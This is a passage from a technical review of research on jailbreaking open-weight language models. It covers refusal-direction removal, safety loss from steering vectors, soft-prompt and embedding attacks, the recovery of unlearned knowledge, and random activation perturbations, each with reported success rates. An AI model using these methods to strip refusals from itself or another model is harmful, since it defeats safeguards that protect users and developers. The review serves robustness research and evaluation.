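The advantage of removing several directions over removing the averaged direction varies greatly, from about six points in Qwen2.5-3B to 73 points in Llama-3-8B. The Llama-2-7B comparison is less certain because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for the averaged direction. The comparisons also favour the new method because its search directly maximised attack success, trying hundreds of combinations for the larger sets, and because it removed several directions at once, whereas the gradient method removed only its single best one.

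Many of the 16 directions had moderate or high cosine similarity with one another and with the averaged direction. Piras and colleagues take this as evidence against requiring the directions to be at right angles to one another. Besides stopping refusals, removing seven directions from Llama-2-7B caused the model to lose much of its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, reducing the distance between their average activations from 8.82 to 2.18.

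### One control or several

Different refusal directions can have nearly the same effect on whether a model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to requests that lack information or ask for something a language model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. With any one of them added at the strength reported, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal, with some leading the model to cite safety or the law and others leading it to point out that it is not human.

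Rates this close to 100% are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any direction that works at all will produce similar rates when the push is strong enough. But the trade-off between proper and needless refusals was also broadly similar at lower strengths, and randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features had much weaker effects.

Removing the directions gave different results. On a pool of refused prompts of all kinds, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction averaged over a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. In Qwen-7B, removing an individual direction stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals, and removing the mixed one stopped 87.1%. Almost any refusal direction can therefore make a model refuse more, but the choice of direction matters to an attacker who wants it to refuse less. The mixed direction is still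 a single vector, so removing one well-chosen direction can stop most refusals.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal in open-weight models, also points out that an attacker may not have to remove several dimensions even if a model represents refusal in several. It is also unclear whether the different methods find the same dimensions. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found refusal subspaces within seconds in Qwen 2.5 and the reasoning model Qwen 3, but left the relation between subspaces from different methods to future work.

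### Steering vectors made for harmless purposes

Developers can use steering vectors for ordinary product purposes, such as making a model follow a format. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two such uses on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker could only send text and had no control over the steering.

Xiong and colleagues built a vector to reduce needless refusals, using harmless instructions that were each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. In Llama-3-8B, the vector raised the attack success rate on unmodified requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed.

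The other vector is more informative, since it only encouraged replies in JSON, a structured data format. It came from the difference between prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate on unmodified harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that rewrites requests to be more persuasive succeeded 77% of the time without steering and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks gained two and three successes out of 50, too few to show much.

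Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied what determines the size of such effects. They built vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed the trait and the other its opposite. They then steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 harmful requests, sent either unmodified or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. Steering usually changed the success rate of the unmodified requests by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, some vectors raised the success rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

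A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect attack success. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder to attack. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues compared this similarity with the change in attack success per unit of steering strength, and under one template the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction raised attack success, and those that pointed towards it lowered it. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, where the correlation was only 0.15.

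Small overlaps can matter. On the fitted line for Qwen2.5-32B, lowering the cosine similarity by 0.1 adds about 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with less than 4 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But a unit of strength is one copy of the steering vector, whatever its length, so longer vectors in models with larger activations could explain part of the difference.

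### Removing the overlap

If the overlap with the refusal direction causes the loss of safety, subtracting it from the steering vector should prevent that loss. Li and colleagues tried this, but the average size of the change in attack success fell by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The overlap therefore accounted for only a small part of the effect, even though cosine similarity had explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in those models.

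These results are compatible if a vector that points away from the averaged refusal direction also tends to point away from other refusal directions. The cosine similarity would then predict the total effect, while subtraction would remove only part of it. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that later layers may recreate the component they subtracted. Some of the remaining effect may also come from any disturbance to the activations, since random pushes weakened refusal in tests by Gu and colleagues.

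Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learned which direction to remove. They searched for one whose removal would keep refusal words at least as likely as in the unsteered model on harmful requests, while preserving the intended trait and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on three models, using unmodified requests and six attacks, three of which the search had not used. In the table, "worst" is the highest attack success rate for any combination of trait and attack.

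| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B mean / worst | Qwen2.5-14B mean / worst | Llama-3.1-8B mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Averaged refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

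Removing the averaged refusal direction undid about 45% of the mean increase in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the learned direction brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama close to its own. The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect, averaging 88% of the original change in behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, but refusals of borderline ones rose by up to about four points compared with the original vectors.

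Removing one learned direction was also enough. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by another 1.9 points but cut the steering effect by more than half. Removing four or eight did no better than removing one. This is compatible with the evidence for cones, because a single steering vector may disturb several refusal directions in a fixed proportion, and one direction can then capture their combination.

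Li and Kasneci interpret the learned direction as the part of the steering vector that damages safety. But removing it could improve safety partly by adding a push towards refusal. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the second coordinate promotes refusal. Removing the direction (0.8, −0.6) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which pushes the model towards refusal although the original vector did not. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vectors lowered average attack success at both positive and negative steering strengths, which a simple push along one refusal direction would not do. Still, attack success rates below those of the unsteered model show that the corrected vector can itself make the model safer.

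### Refusal directions and overall sensitivity

These methods all look for directions that affect refusal, so they don't show how the same directions rank by their effect on the output as a whole. Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues favoured directions whose removal barely changes other behaviour. Such directions can still have high overall sensitivity, because removing a direction moves an activation only as far as the activation's own component along it. By the Fisher approximation, a small removal at one layer gives a KL divergence of about ½λc², where c is the size of that component and λ is the sensitivity along the direction. If λ is 0.5, removal causes a KL divergence of 0.01 for a harmless prompt with c = 0.2 and 1 for a harmful prompt with c = 2. Small side effects on harmless prompts may therefore mean only that their activations contain little of the direction.

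Xiong and colleagues measured the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions at each token of fixed replies in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The divergence was largest at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then levelled off. Models usually begin either a refusal or an answer at those tokens, so the steering had the most effect where that choice takes place. Ranking the steering vectors by overall sensitivity would also require the same measurement for other vectors of equal length.

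A local map could also rank refusal directions low on the prompts where they matter most, because a Fisher map understates the effect of pushes towards compliance when refusal is almost certain. The removal test makes a much larger change and can turn the same refusal into an answer.

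## Attacks through soft prompts and input embeddings

Unlike an attack that removes a refusal direction, a soft prompt attack doesn't require the attacker to find that direction first. The attacker specifies how the reply should begin, and a program adjusts the input vectors until the model produces that opening. The success of these attacks suggests a different explanation of jailbreaks, in which the number of values an attacker controls matters more than the model's sensitivity to any particular direction.

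### Why embeddings are easier to search than text

To follow a gradient towards a compliant reply, an attacker must make small changes to the input embeddings. A text attacker can't do this because every position must hold a real token, and swapping one token for another moves the embedding a long way, usually not in the direction of the gradient. A text attack therefore has to test many swaps and keep the ones that help. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens.

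An attacker can adjust all the numbers in a soft prompt at once, each by a small amount. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared the running times of attacks on open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six text attacks, which together tried 727 prompts per harmful request, took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, while an embedding attack took about five seconds.

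In general terms, the attacker looks for the soft prompt e that maximises

log P(y | x, e)

where x is the harmful request and y is the start of a compliant reply. The model's weights stay fixed. An individual attack fits e to a single request, while a universal attack fits one e to many requests, and the attacker can then reuse it on new ones. The objective contains no term for refusal directions or hidden layers, and it usually sets no limit on how far the vectors can move from the embeddings of real tokens.

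### Soft prompts against safety training

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on four older open models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and the content classifier Llama Guard. Individual attacks succeeded on every request in three of the models and on at least 99.4% in Vicuna. An attack counted as successful if any reply generated during the optimisation contained no refusal phrase. For Llama 2, one configuration's success rate was 68.5% when the researchers counted only the reply generated when the model first gave a compliant opening, and 100% when they counted all the replies.

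Besides matching keywords, Schwinn and colleagues measured how predictable and toxic the replies were. The attacked models' replies were at least as predictable as their normal ones, which suggests that the text was fluent. A toxicity classifier scored the replies of three of the four models significantly higher under attack, with Vicuna the exception. The researchers did not check whether the replies were correct, so the success rates measure how often the models stopped refusing but not how useful their answers were.

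Individual attacks were also fast, producing a compliant opening after nine optimisation steps on average. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks. They compared a universal attack on Llama 2 with fine-tuning the model to comply. Fine-tuning for 50 steps gave an attack success rate of 88.8%. A soft prompt fitted to a quarter of the requests and tested on the rest matched this rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90.

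Adding more vectors to the soft prompt did not always make the attack more successful. In universal attacks on Vicuna, the success rate at the end of the optimisation fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the soft prompt grew longer. A longer soft prompt can fit the chosen openings more closely, but it can also overfit, so that the model produces the opening without the answer that should follow.

Defences developed since then have not clearly stopped embedding attacks. Circuit breaking, one of the best known, trains a model to disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful replies. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that an embedding attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on a defended Mistral-7B and 9.6% on a defended Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved the attack's optimisation and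 raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated 20 replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

The final increase came partly from the extra attempts, but the first came from a better search that required no additional computation. Schwinn and Geisler argue that an attack with no limit on its vectors should nearly always succeed, as it does in other fields, so a low success rate may mean the search was poor. They recommend embedding attacks as a sanity check on claims of robustness.

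Results for newer models are less specific to embedding attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including Qwen3 and five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. One attack acted on embeddings and the others fine-tuned the weights. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by at most 10%. The most severe attack was typically a form of fine-tuning, so these worst-case scores do not show how well the embedding attack works.

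Embedding attacks can also help predict how well a model will resist text attacks, though simply sending it plain harmful requests may predict this better. Beyer and colleagues found that, across six model families, the success rate of plain requests ranked the models most accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.94 to the results of a set of six text attacks. Embedding attacks were more useful when only a few requests were available, because a robust model may refuse every plain request in a small sample.

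### Recovering supposedly deleted knowledge

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. With the best embedding attack, the unlearned model gave the correct answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions.

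This suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, but the original model had only one try at each question. Sampling 100 replies from the unlearned model without any attack produced a correct answer to 27.8% of the questions, so repeated attempts could account for much of the recovery.

A soft prompt may also supply the answer itself. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, optimised soft prompts to produce specified answers about fictional authors. For Llama 2, this took an average of 3.1 vectors when the model had not been trained on the facts, 3.0 when it had, and between 3.1 and 3.4 when it had then unlearned them. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single vector could also make a model output 150 random characters. Making a model output a particular text with a soft prompt therefore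 does not show that the model already contained that information.

This criticism applies less directly to the Harry Potter result. Schwinn and colleagues optimised for an opening that did not contain the answer, so the answer had to come from the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, which tested eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology knowledge. They used universal attacks, which cannot contain a separate answer for each question. Every method was vulnerable to some attack, and fine-tuning recovered the knowledge especially well.

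Likewise, in a jailbreak, an optimised soft prompt can force a model to begin with a compliant phrase, but any useful instructions that follow must come from what the model learned in training, unless the attacker also optimised the prompt to produce them.

### How much text an attacker can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate word for word. Fort added freely chosen vectors to the activations of the first few tokens, immediately after the embedding layer, and optimised them to produce a string of random tokens. The main measure was the string length at which the attack succeeded half the time. This length grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

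t = κa

Here a is the number of controlled tokens, t is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate, and κ is a constant for each model.

Fort explains κ by counting bits. An activation of d numbers, each stored with p bits, gives the attacker dp bits to set. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to control each bit of output, then

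κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

With d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,000 and χ = 20, the attacker controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits per token. Specifying each output token takes about 15.6 bits, which requires 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits of input, so κ is 8,192 / 312, or about 26. Controlling the activations of one token would therefore let the attacker dictate about 26 output tokens, and controlling those of four would allow about 105. Fort measured a κ of 24.2 for Pythia-70M, which has this width.

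Fort calculated χ from the measured values of κ, so that agreement does not test the formula. The testable prediction is that χ stays about the same across models, which would make κ proportional to the width d.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check on Fort's results. To study text compression, Kuratov and colleagues optimised a single input vector until a model could reproduce a whole passage from it. The table compares their results for random words with Fort's for random tokens. The success criteria differ, because Kuratov and colleagues required 99% of the tokens to be correct.

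| Model | Width d | Fort: κ | Fort: χ | Kuratov and colleagues: random text from one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | – |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 65 tokens |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 72 tokens |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 139 tokens |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | – |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | – |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | – |
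| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | – | 316 tokens |

The two studies agree closely for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 512 tokens of ordinary text from one vector and 14 times as many, 7,168, from 16 vectors.

The prediction about width is less accurate. Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1 have the same width, but κ is three times as large in Pythia. Llama-3.2-1B also has this width and reproduced more than twice as much random text as Pythia-1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the quality of pretraining affects how much of a vector's theoretical capacity a model can use. The number of dimensions an attacker controls is therefore a good guide to how much they can dictate within a single model, but a weaker guide to differences between models.

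A vector's capacity is better measured in bits than in tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector in Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book but only 792 tokens of random words, because the model can predict much of the book without the vector. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar amount for both, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. Making a model produce an opening that it gives a one-in-a-million probability takes only about 20 bits. If these figures carry over to models trained to refuse, a single free vector has far more capacity than a jailbreak needs.

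### Embeddings compared with whole tokens

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of the prompt. Dictating one output token required replacing about eight prompt tokens, compared with controlling about 1/24 of one token's activations. By this measure, control over activations is about 200 times as powerful as control over tokens.

If each bit were equally effective, choosing an activation would be about 525 times as powerful as choosing a token, because an activation gives the attacker 8,192 bits and a token gives 15.6. The measured ratio was 200, so a bit of text was about 2.6 times as effective as a bit of activation. Fort considers the predicted and measured ratios a close match for such a simple theory, and suggests that tokens do better per bit because models train on them and not on arbitrary vectors.

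The gap of 2.6 is probably an underestimate. Fort chose the tokens one at a time, keeping the best at each position, which can miss tokens that work only in combination. A better search might need fewer than eight tokens, which would make text more effective per bit and move the result further from the theory's prediction. The comparison also comes from one very small model with no safety training.

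### Whether an attacker needs a sensitive direction

Fort concludes that adversarial attacks result from a mismatch between the dimensions of the input and the output. The space of possible inputs can be divided into regions, one for each possible output. When there are many input dimensions and few outputs, each region can border most of the others, so there is usually a nearby input that gives the output an attacker wants. Most regions do not touch if there are far more outputs than input dimensions.

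On this account, a jailbreak may not need an unusually sensitive direction. With κ at 26, forcing a ten-token opening would use less than 40% of the capacity of one token's activations. Many different vectors should therefore work, and a sensitivity map might not show which one an optimiser would find.

One of Fort's experiments appears to support this. When the attacker could change only a random subset of the numbers in an activation, the amount of text they could dictate was proportional to the size of the subset. How many numbers the attacker controlled seemed to matter more than which ones.

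But this does not rule out sensitive directions, because Fort set no limit on the length of the added vectors. If the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), an attacker who controls only the first number can still move the activation along it. Changing that number by five moves the activation three units in the sensitive direction. An attacker who controls fewer numbers needs a longer vector for the same effect, but this hardly matters if the vector can be any length. Sensitivity is the effect of adding a vector of a given length, whereas Fort's law describes what an attacker can achieve with vectors of any length. Fort suggested testing vectors of limited length in future work.

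The main alternative explanation is superposition, the overlap between the directions of a model's features. An attacker can make small changes to many unrelated features, and their overlaps add up to a large change in the targeted feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compressed 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They varied the number of features the networks stored by changing how often each input was active. The networks generally became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. An attacker could always change all 100 inputs, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference.

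Gorton and Lewis then trained the networks to resist attacks, which reduced superposition. They found signs of the same effect in ResNet18, an image classifier, where they had to infer superposition from how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations. They could not test whether reducing superposition would make a full-sized model more robust, because they had no way to change it directly in one.

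Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the direction of the attack itself. Their small networks compressed evidence for several classes into fewer hidden dimensions. If W maps the input to the hidden layer, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions from which the network reads two classes, the most efficient change δ for turning class 1 into class 2 is

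δ ∝ Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

Attacks found by optimisation had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and the attacks follow a gradient. In a more informative test, the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes. It then stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed, although the attacker could still change every input.

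In image classifiers, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of attacks well only under heavy compression. On a ten-class task, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the classifier had two dimensions before the final step and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

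These experiments also define an attack more narrowly. In the small networks, a change counted only if the evidence still favoured the original class, so an attacker could not succeed by replacing the input with another. Fort's attack and soft prompts don't have to meet this condition, which may partly explain why the two lines of work reach different conclusions.

A newer version of the dimension-based explanation can account for differences between models with the same number of inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the region of inputs that an image classifier confidently assigns to a class. In a standard classifier with 3,072 inputs, this region extended along about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of a class varied along only 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close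 to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to move it into the region.

Across 18 classifiers, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, and random images lay further from those regions. Even the most robust models had regions of about 250 dimensions by the same measure. The evidence is correlational, and Salvatore and colleagues leave language models to future work. The correlation is also compatible with superposition, since a network with less overlap between features might assign fewer strange inputs to each class.

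Evidence from language models' embeddings is mixed. Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, identified dimensions that were sensitive to toxicity and weakened them with a linear transformation. The attack succeeded on an average of 88.61% of requests across five open models, so targeting particular dimensions can be enough. By contrast, *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports that effective perturbations spread broadly across the embedding dimensions. That finding seems to favour dimension counting, but a perturbation that changes thousands of numbers could still lie along one sensitive direction.

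## Attacks that add a perturbation to hidden activations

The vectors in a soft prompt can be any length, so the attack's success is weak evidence of which directions are sensitive. Adding a fixed-length vector to hidden activations tests sensitivity more directly, because an attacker can compare directions at equal length. Gu and colleagues made this comparison for random vectors and vectors computed from gradients.

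### A probe and an attack

Gu and colleagues measure sensitivity by the negative log-likelihood of the model's original reply. If a model answers the prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this quantity is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A perturbation that raises L makes the original reply less likely. Suppose a three-token refusal has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so L is about 0.43. If a perturbation lowers the first probability to 0.3 and doesn't change the others, L rises to about 1.53.

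The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, which raise the loss on the correct label. It avoids the need to write a target answer for each request. However, a rise in L does not show that the model now answers the request.

The basic version of the attack adds a random vector before generating each new token, so it doesn't use the probe to choose the vector. The gradient version chooses the vector using the loss on a target text, not the loss on the original reply. Both versions raised L on the original replies, the gradient version more so. The probe is therefore mostly useful for describing these attacks after the fact.

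Gu and colleagues tested the random version on 12 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including four reasoning models. They took the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and attacked every layer separately. The models have 432 layers between them, which gave 43,200 replies. Three success rates summarise the results:

- the layer rate, which is the share of requests for which the attack works at a given layer
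- the worst-layer rate, which is the highest of a model's layer rates
- the any-layer rate, which is the share of requests for which the attack works at one or more layers

For example, if an attack on four requests works on the first two at one layer and on only the third at another, the layer rates are 50% and 25%. The worst-layer rate is 50% and the any-layer rate is 75%. Under the any-layer rate, an attacker gets one try per layer, and the models had 28 to 80 layers.

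### Random and gradient-guided vectors

The table gives the worst-layer rate for four of the models, with the any-layer rate in brackets. The two Instruct models were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, while the other two are base models.

| Model | Random vector | Gradient from a compliant text | Gradient from a refusal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% (96%) | 73% (100%) | 47% (76%) |
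| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% (89%) | 74% (100%) | 28% (73%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% (99%) | 64% (99%) | 47% (92%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% (96%) | 82% (99%) | 49% (83%) |

Using the gradient from a compliant text doubled the worst-layer rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it by 29 points in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It made no clear difference in the base Llama model.

The doubling is probably an overestimate. When Gu and colleagues repeated the random attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three random seeds, the worst-layer rates were 42%, 56% and 65%. Compared with their average of 54%, the gradient adds 28 percentage points instead of 41.

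The judge, a language model called QwQ-32B, is another source of error. Its labels matched human labels on 79 of 100 test replies, compared with 62 for GPT-4. QwQ-32B was instructed to treat harmless nonsense as safe, which avoids the worst problem with keyword matching, but its 21% error rate is still large compared with some differences in the table.

A successful attack also doesn't necessarily produce a useful answer. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the perturbed model's reply introduces a guide but contains no instructions.

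The benchmark of successful attacks used a stricter check. The judge saw the original and perturbed replies together and had to confirm that a safe reply had become unsafe. Of 29,600 attempts across the 296 layers of eight models (100 per layer), 4,862 passed, or about 16%. This average is a better estimate than the worst-layer rate of how often a random vector succeeds at an arbitrary layer.

Gu and colleagues also combined their attack with GCG, a text attack that searches for an effective string of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone succeeded on 14% of requests and the combination on 93%. But random vectors alone reached 96% by the any-layer measure, although with a different reply length. Most of the combination's success may therefore come from the perturbation and the number of layers tried.

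### Vulnerable layers

Gu and colleagues report that successful attacks concentrate in certain "fragile layers". Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.8 between the worst-layer and any-layer rates across models. This is weak evidence because a model equally vulnerable at every layer could also have high rates for both. The difference between the 16% average and the worst-layer rates of 41% to 69% is more persuasive, although the 16% comes from the stricter check and a wider set of models.

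The weakness usually extends beyond one layer. On the benchmark, attacks on the worst layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 35% of the time, as did attacks on the nearest layers before and after it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rates were 57% before the worst layer, 60% at the worst layer and 53% after it. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a sharper peak, with rates of 20%, 36% and 30%. Different layers also tended to fail on the same requests.

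The most vulnerable layer on the benchmark varied by model. It was about a third of the way through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, just past the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at the very end of the base Qwen model. Random variation may account for some of this, because the most vulnerable layer is the one with the highest of many noisy estimates.

In *Steering in the Shadows*, Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) identify a "high-gain" region of the residual stream, where the model amplifies small, well-aligned perturbations as it generates text. It is unclear whether this amplification explains the fragile layers, because a random vector is unlikely to be well aligned with any particular direction, and Gu's team used perturbations that were not small.

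### The size of the perturbation

Gu and colleagues describe their perturbations as "small" and conclude that aligned models lack local robustness. Their method implies otherwise. Before adding a vector δ to an activation h, they rescale it so that its numbers have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the numbers in h. If both vectors have d numbers, then

‖δ‖² = d(μ² + σ²) = ‖h‖²

The perturbation is therefore exactly as long as the activation itself.

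The rotation depends on the angle between the two vectors. When δ is random, the cosine of this angle is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

which is close to zero if the mean is small compared with the spread. The vectors are then nearly perpendicular. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector halfway between them, so the activation turns by about 45° and becomes about 41% longer.

The activation (3, −3, 1, −1) and the perturbation (1, −1, −3, 3) are perpendicular, and both have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. Their sum is (4, −4, −2, 2), which is 45° from the original activation. Raising the mean of both vectors would reduce this rotation somewhat. If the mean were half the standard deviation, the cosine between the two vectors would be 0.2 and the rotation would be about 39°.

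Later layers rescale the activation before they process it. This shrinks the original activation to about 71% of its former length, and the random vector contributes just as much, so the change is hard to call minor.

Gu and colleagues say the rescaling keeps perturbations statistically aligned with normal activations. But later layers receive the sum h + δ, which has twice the mean of a normal activation and about 1.4 times the standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation also capture little of a pattern across thousands of dimensions.

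Rescaling keeps the perturbation in proportion to the activation. Without it, a random vector of 4,096 standard normal numbers would have a length of about 64 at every layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the rescaled attack raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, from 4.0 to 7.8, which suggests that the replies remained fairly fluent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are harder to interpret because even its unperturbed replies had a perplexity of 886, which is implausibly high for text that the model itself wrote.

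The size of a perturbation can also be compared with plateau widths. Heimersheim and Mendel found that plateaus in GPT-2 Small end at about 40°, so a 45° rotation would move an activation just past the edge. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 Small is much smaller than the models that Gu's team attacked and has no refusal training, so plateau widths may differ in those models. A model could also have wide plateaus around its normal activations and still fail this test.

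Repeating the perturbation for each new token adds to its effect. Gu and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions grew steadily over the reply, as did the success rate. Part of the growth in KL divergence would have occurred anyway, because once the normal and perturbed replies contain different words, the model is continuing two different texts.

A direct test of local robustness would vary the length of the perturbation to find the shortest one that works. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they plotted loss as they increased a gradient-based perturbation and a random one from zero to full strength. Loss rose more sharply along the gradient-based direction. However, they used 20 samples and the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose original replies may not have been refusals.

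### Gradients from a refusal text

The last column of the earlier table bears most directly on whether sensitivity can identify attack directions. At the worst layer, vectors computed from a refusal text did worse than random ones in three of the four models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the refusal-based vectors reached 49% and the random ones 41%, but random vectors averaged 54% over three seeds. The refusal-based vectors did worse in all four models by the any-layer measure.

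Gu and colleagues suggest that compliant texts work better because safety training has made them unlikely, which gives them a stronger gradient. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they rescale every vector to the same length regardless of the gradient's strength, so only the vector's direction can make a difference.

The published formula makes the result more puzzling. It adds a vector based on the signs of the gradient of the loss on a target text. The loss is high when the text is unlikely, so the gradient points towards activations that make the text less likely. To a first approximation, adding the vector should therefore make compliance less likely when the target text is compliant and refusal less likely when it is a refusal, but the success rates show the opposite pattern.

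The formula may have the wrong sign, and the experiments may have subtracted the gradient. If so, the results make sense, because vectors that push towards compliance generally do better than random ones and vectors that push towards refusal do worse. Direction would then matter a great deal, and the useful direction would be the one that favours compliance.

Alternatively, the formula may be correct. The refusal-based vector would then follow the gradient that most quickly makes a refusal less likely, which is very nearly what the probe measures for a model that normally refuses. If so, the vector could do worse than a random one because the probe's gradient poorly predicts the effect of a perturbation as large as the activation itself.

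A sign error seems more likely because it is a simple explanation for the order of the results. But if there was one, vectors meant to encourage refusal still jailbroke Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 28% of requests at its worst layer and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49%. Much of the attack's success would then come from the size of the perturbation, regardless of its direction.

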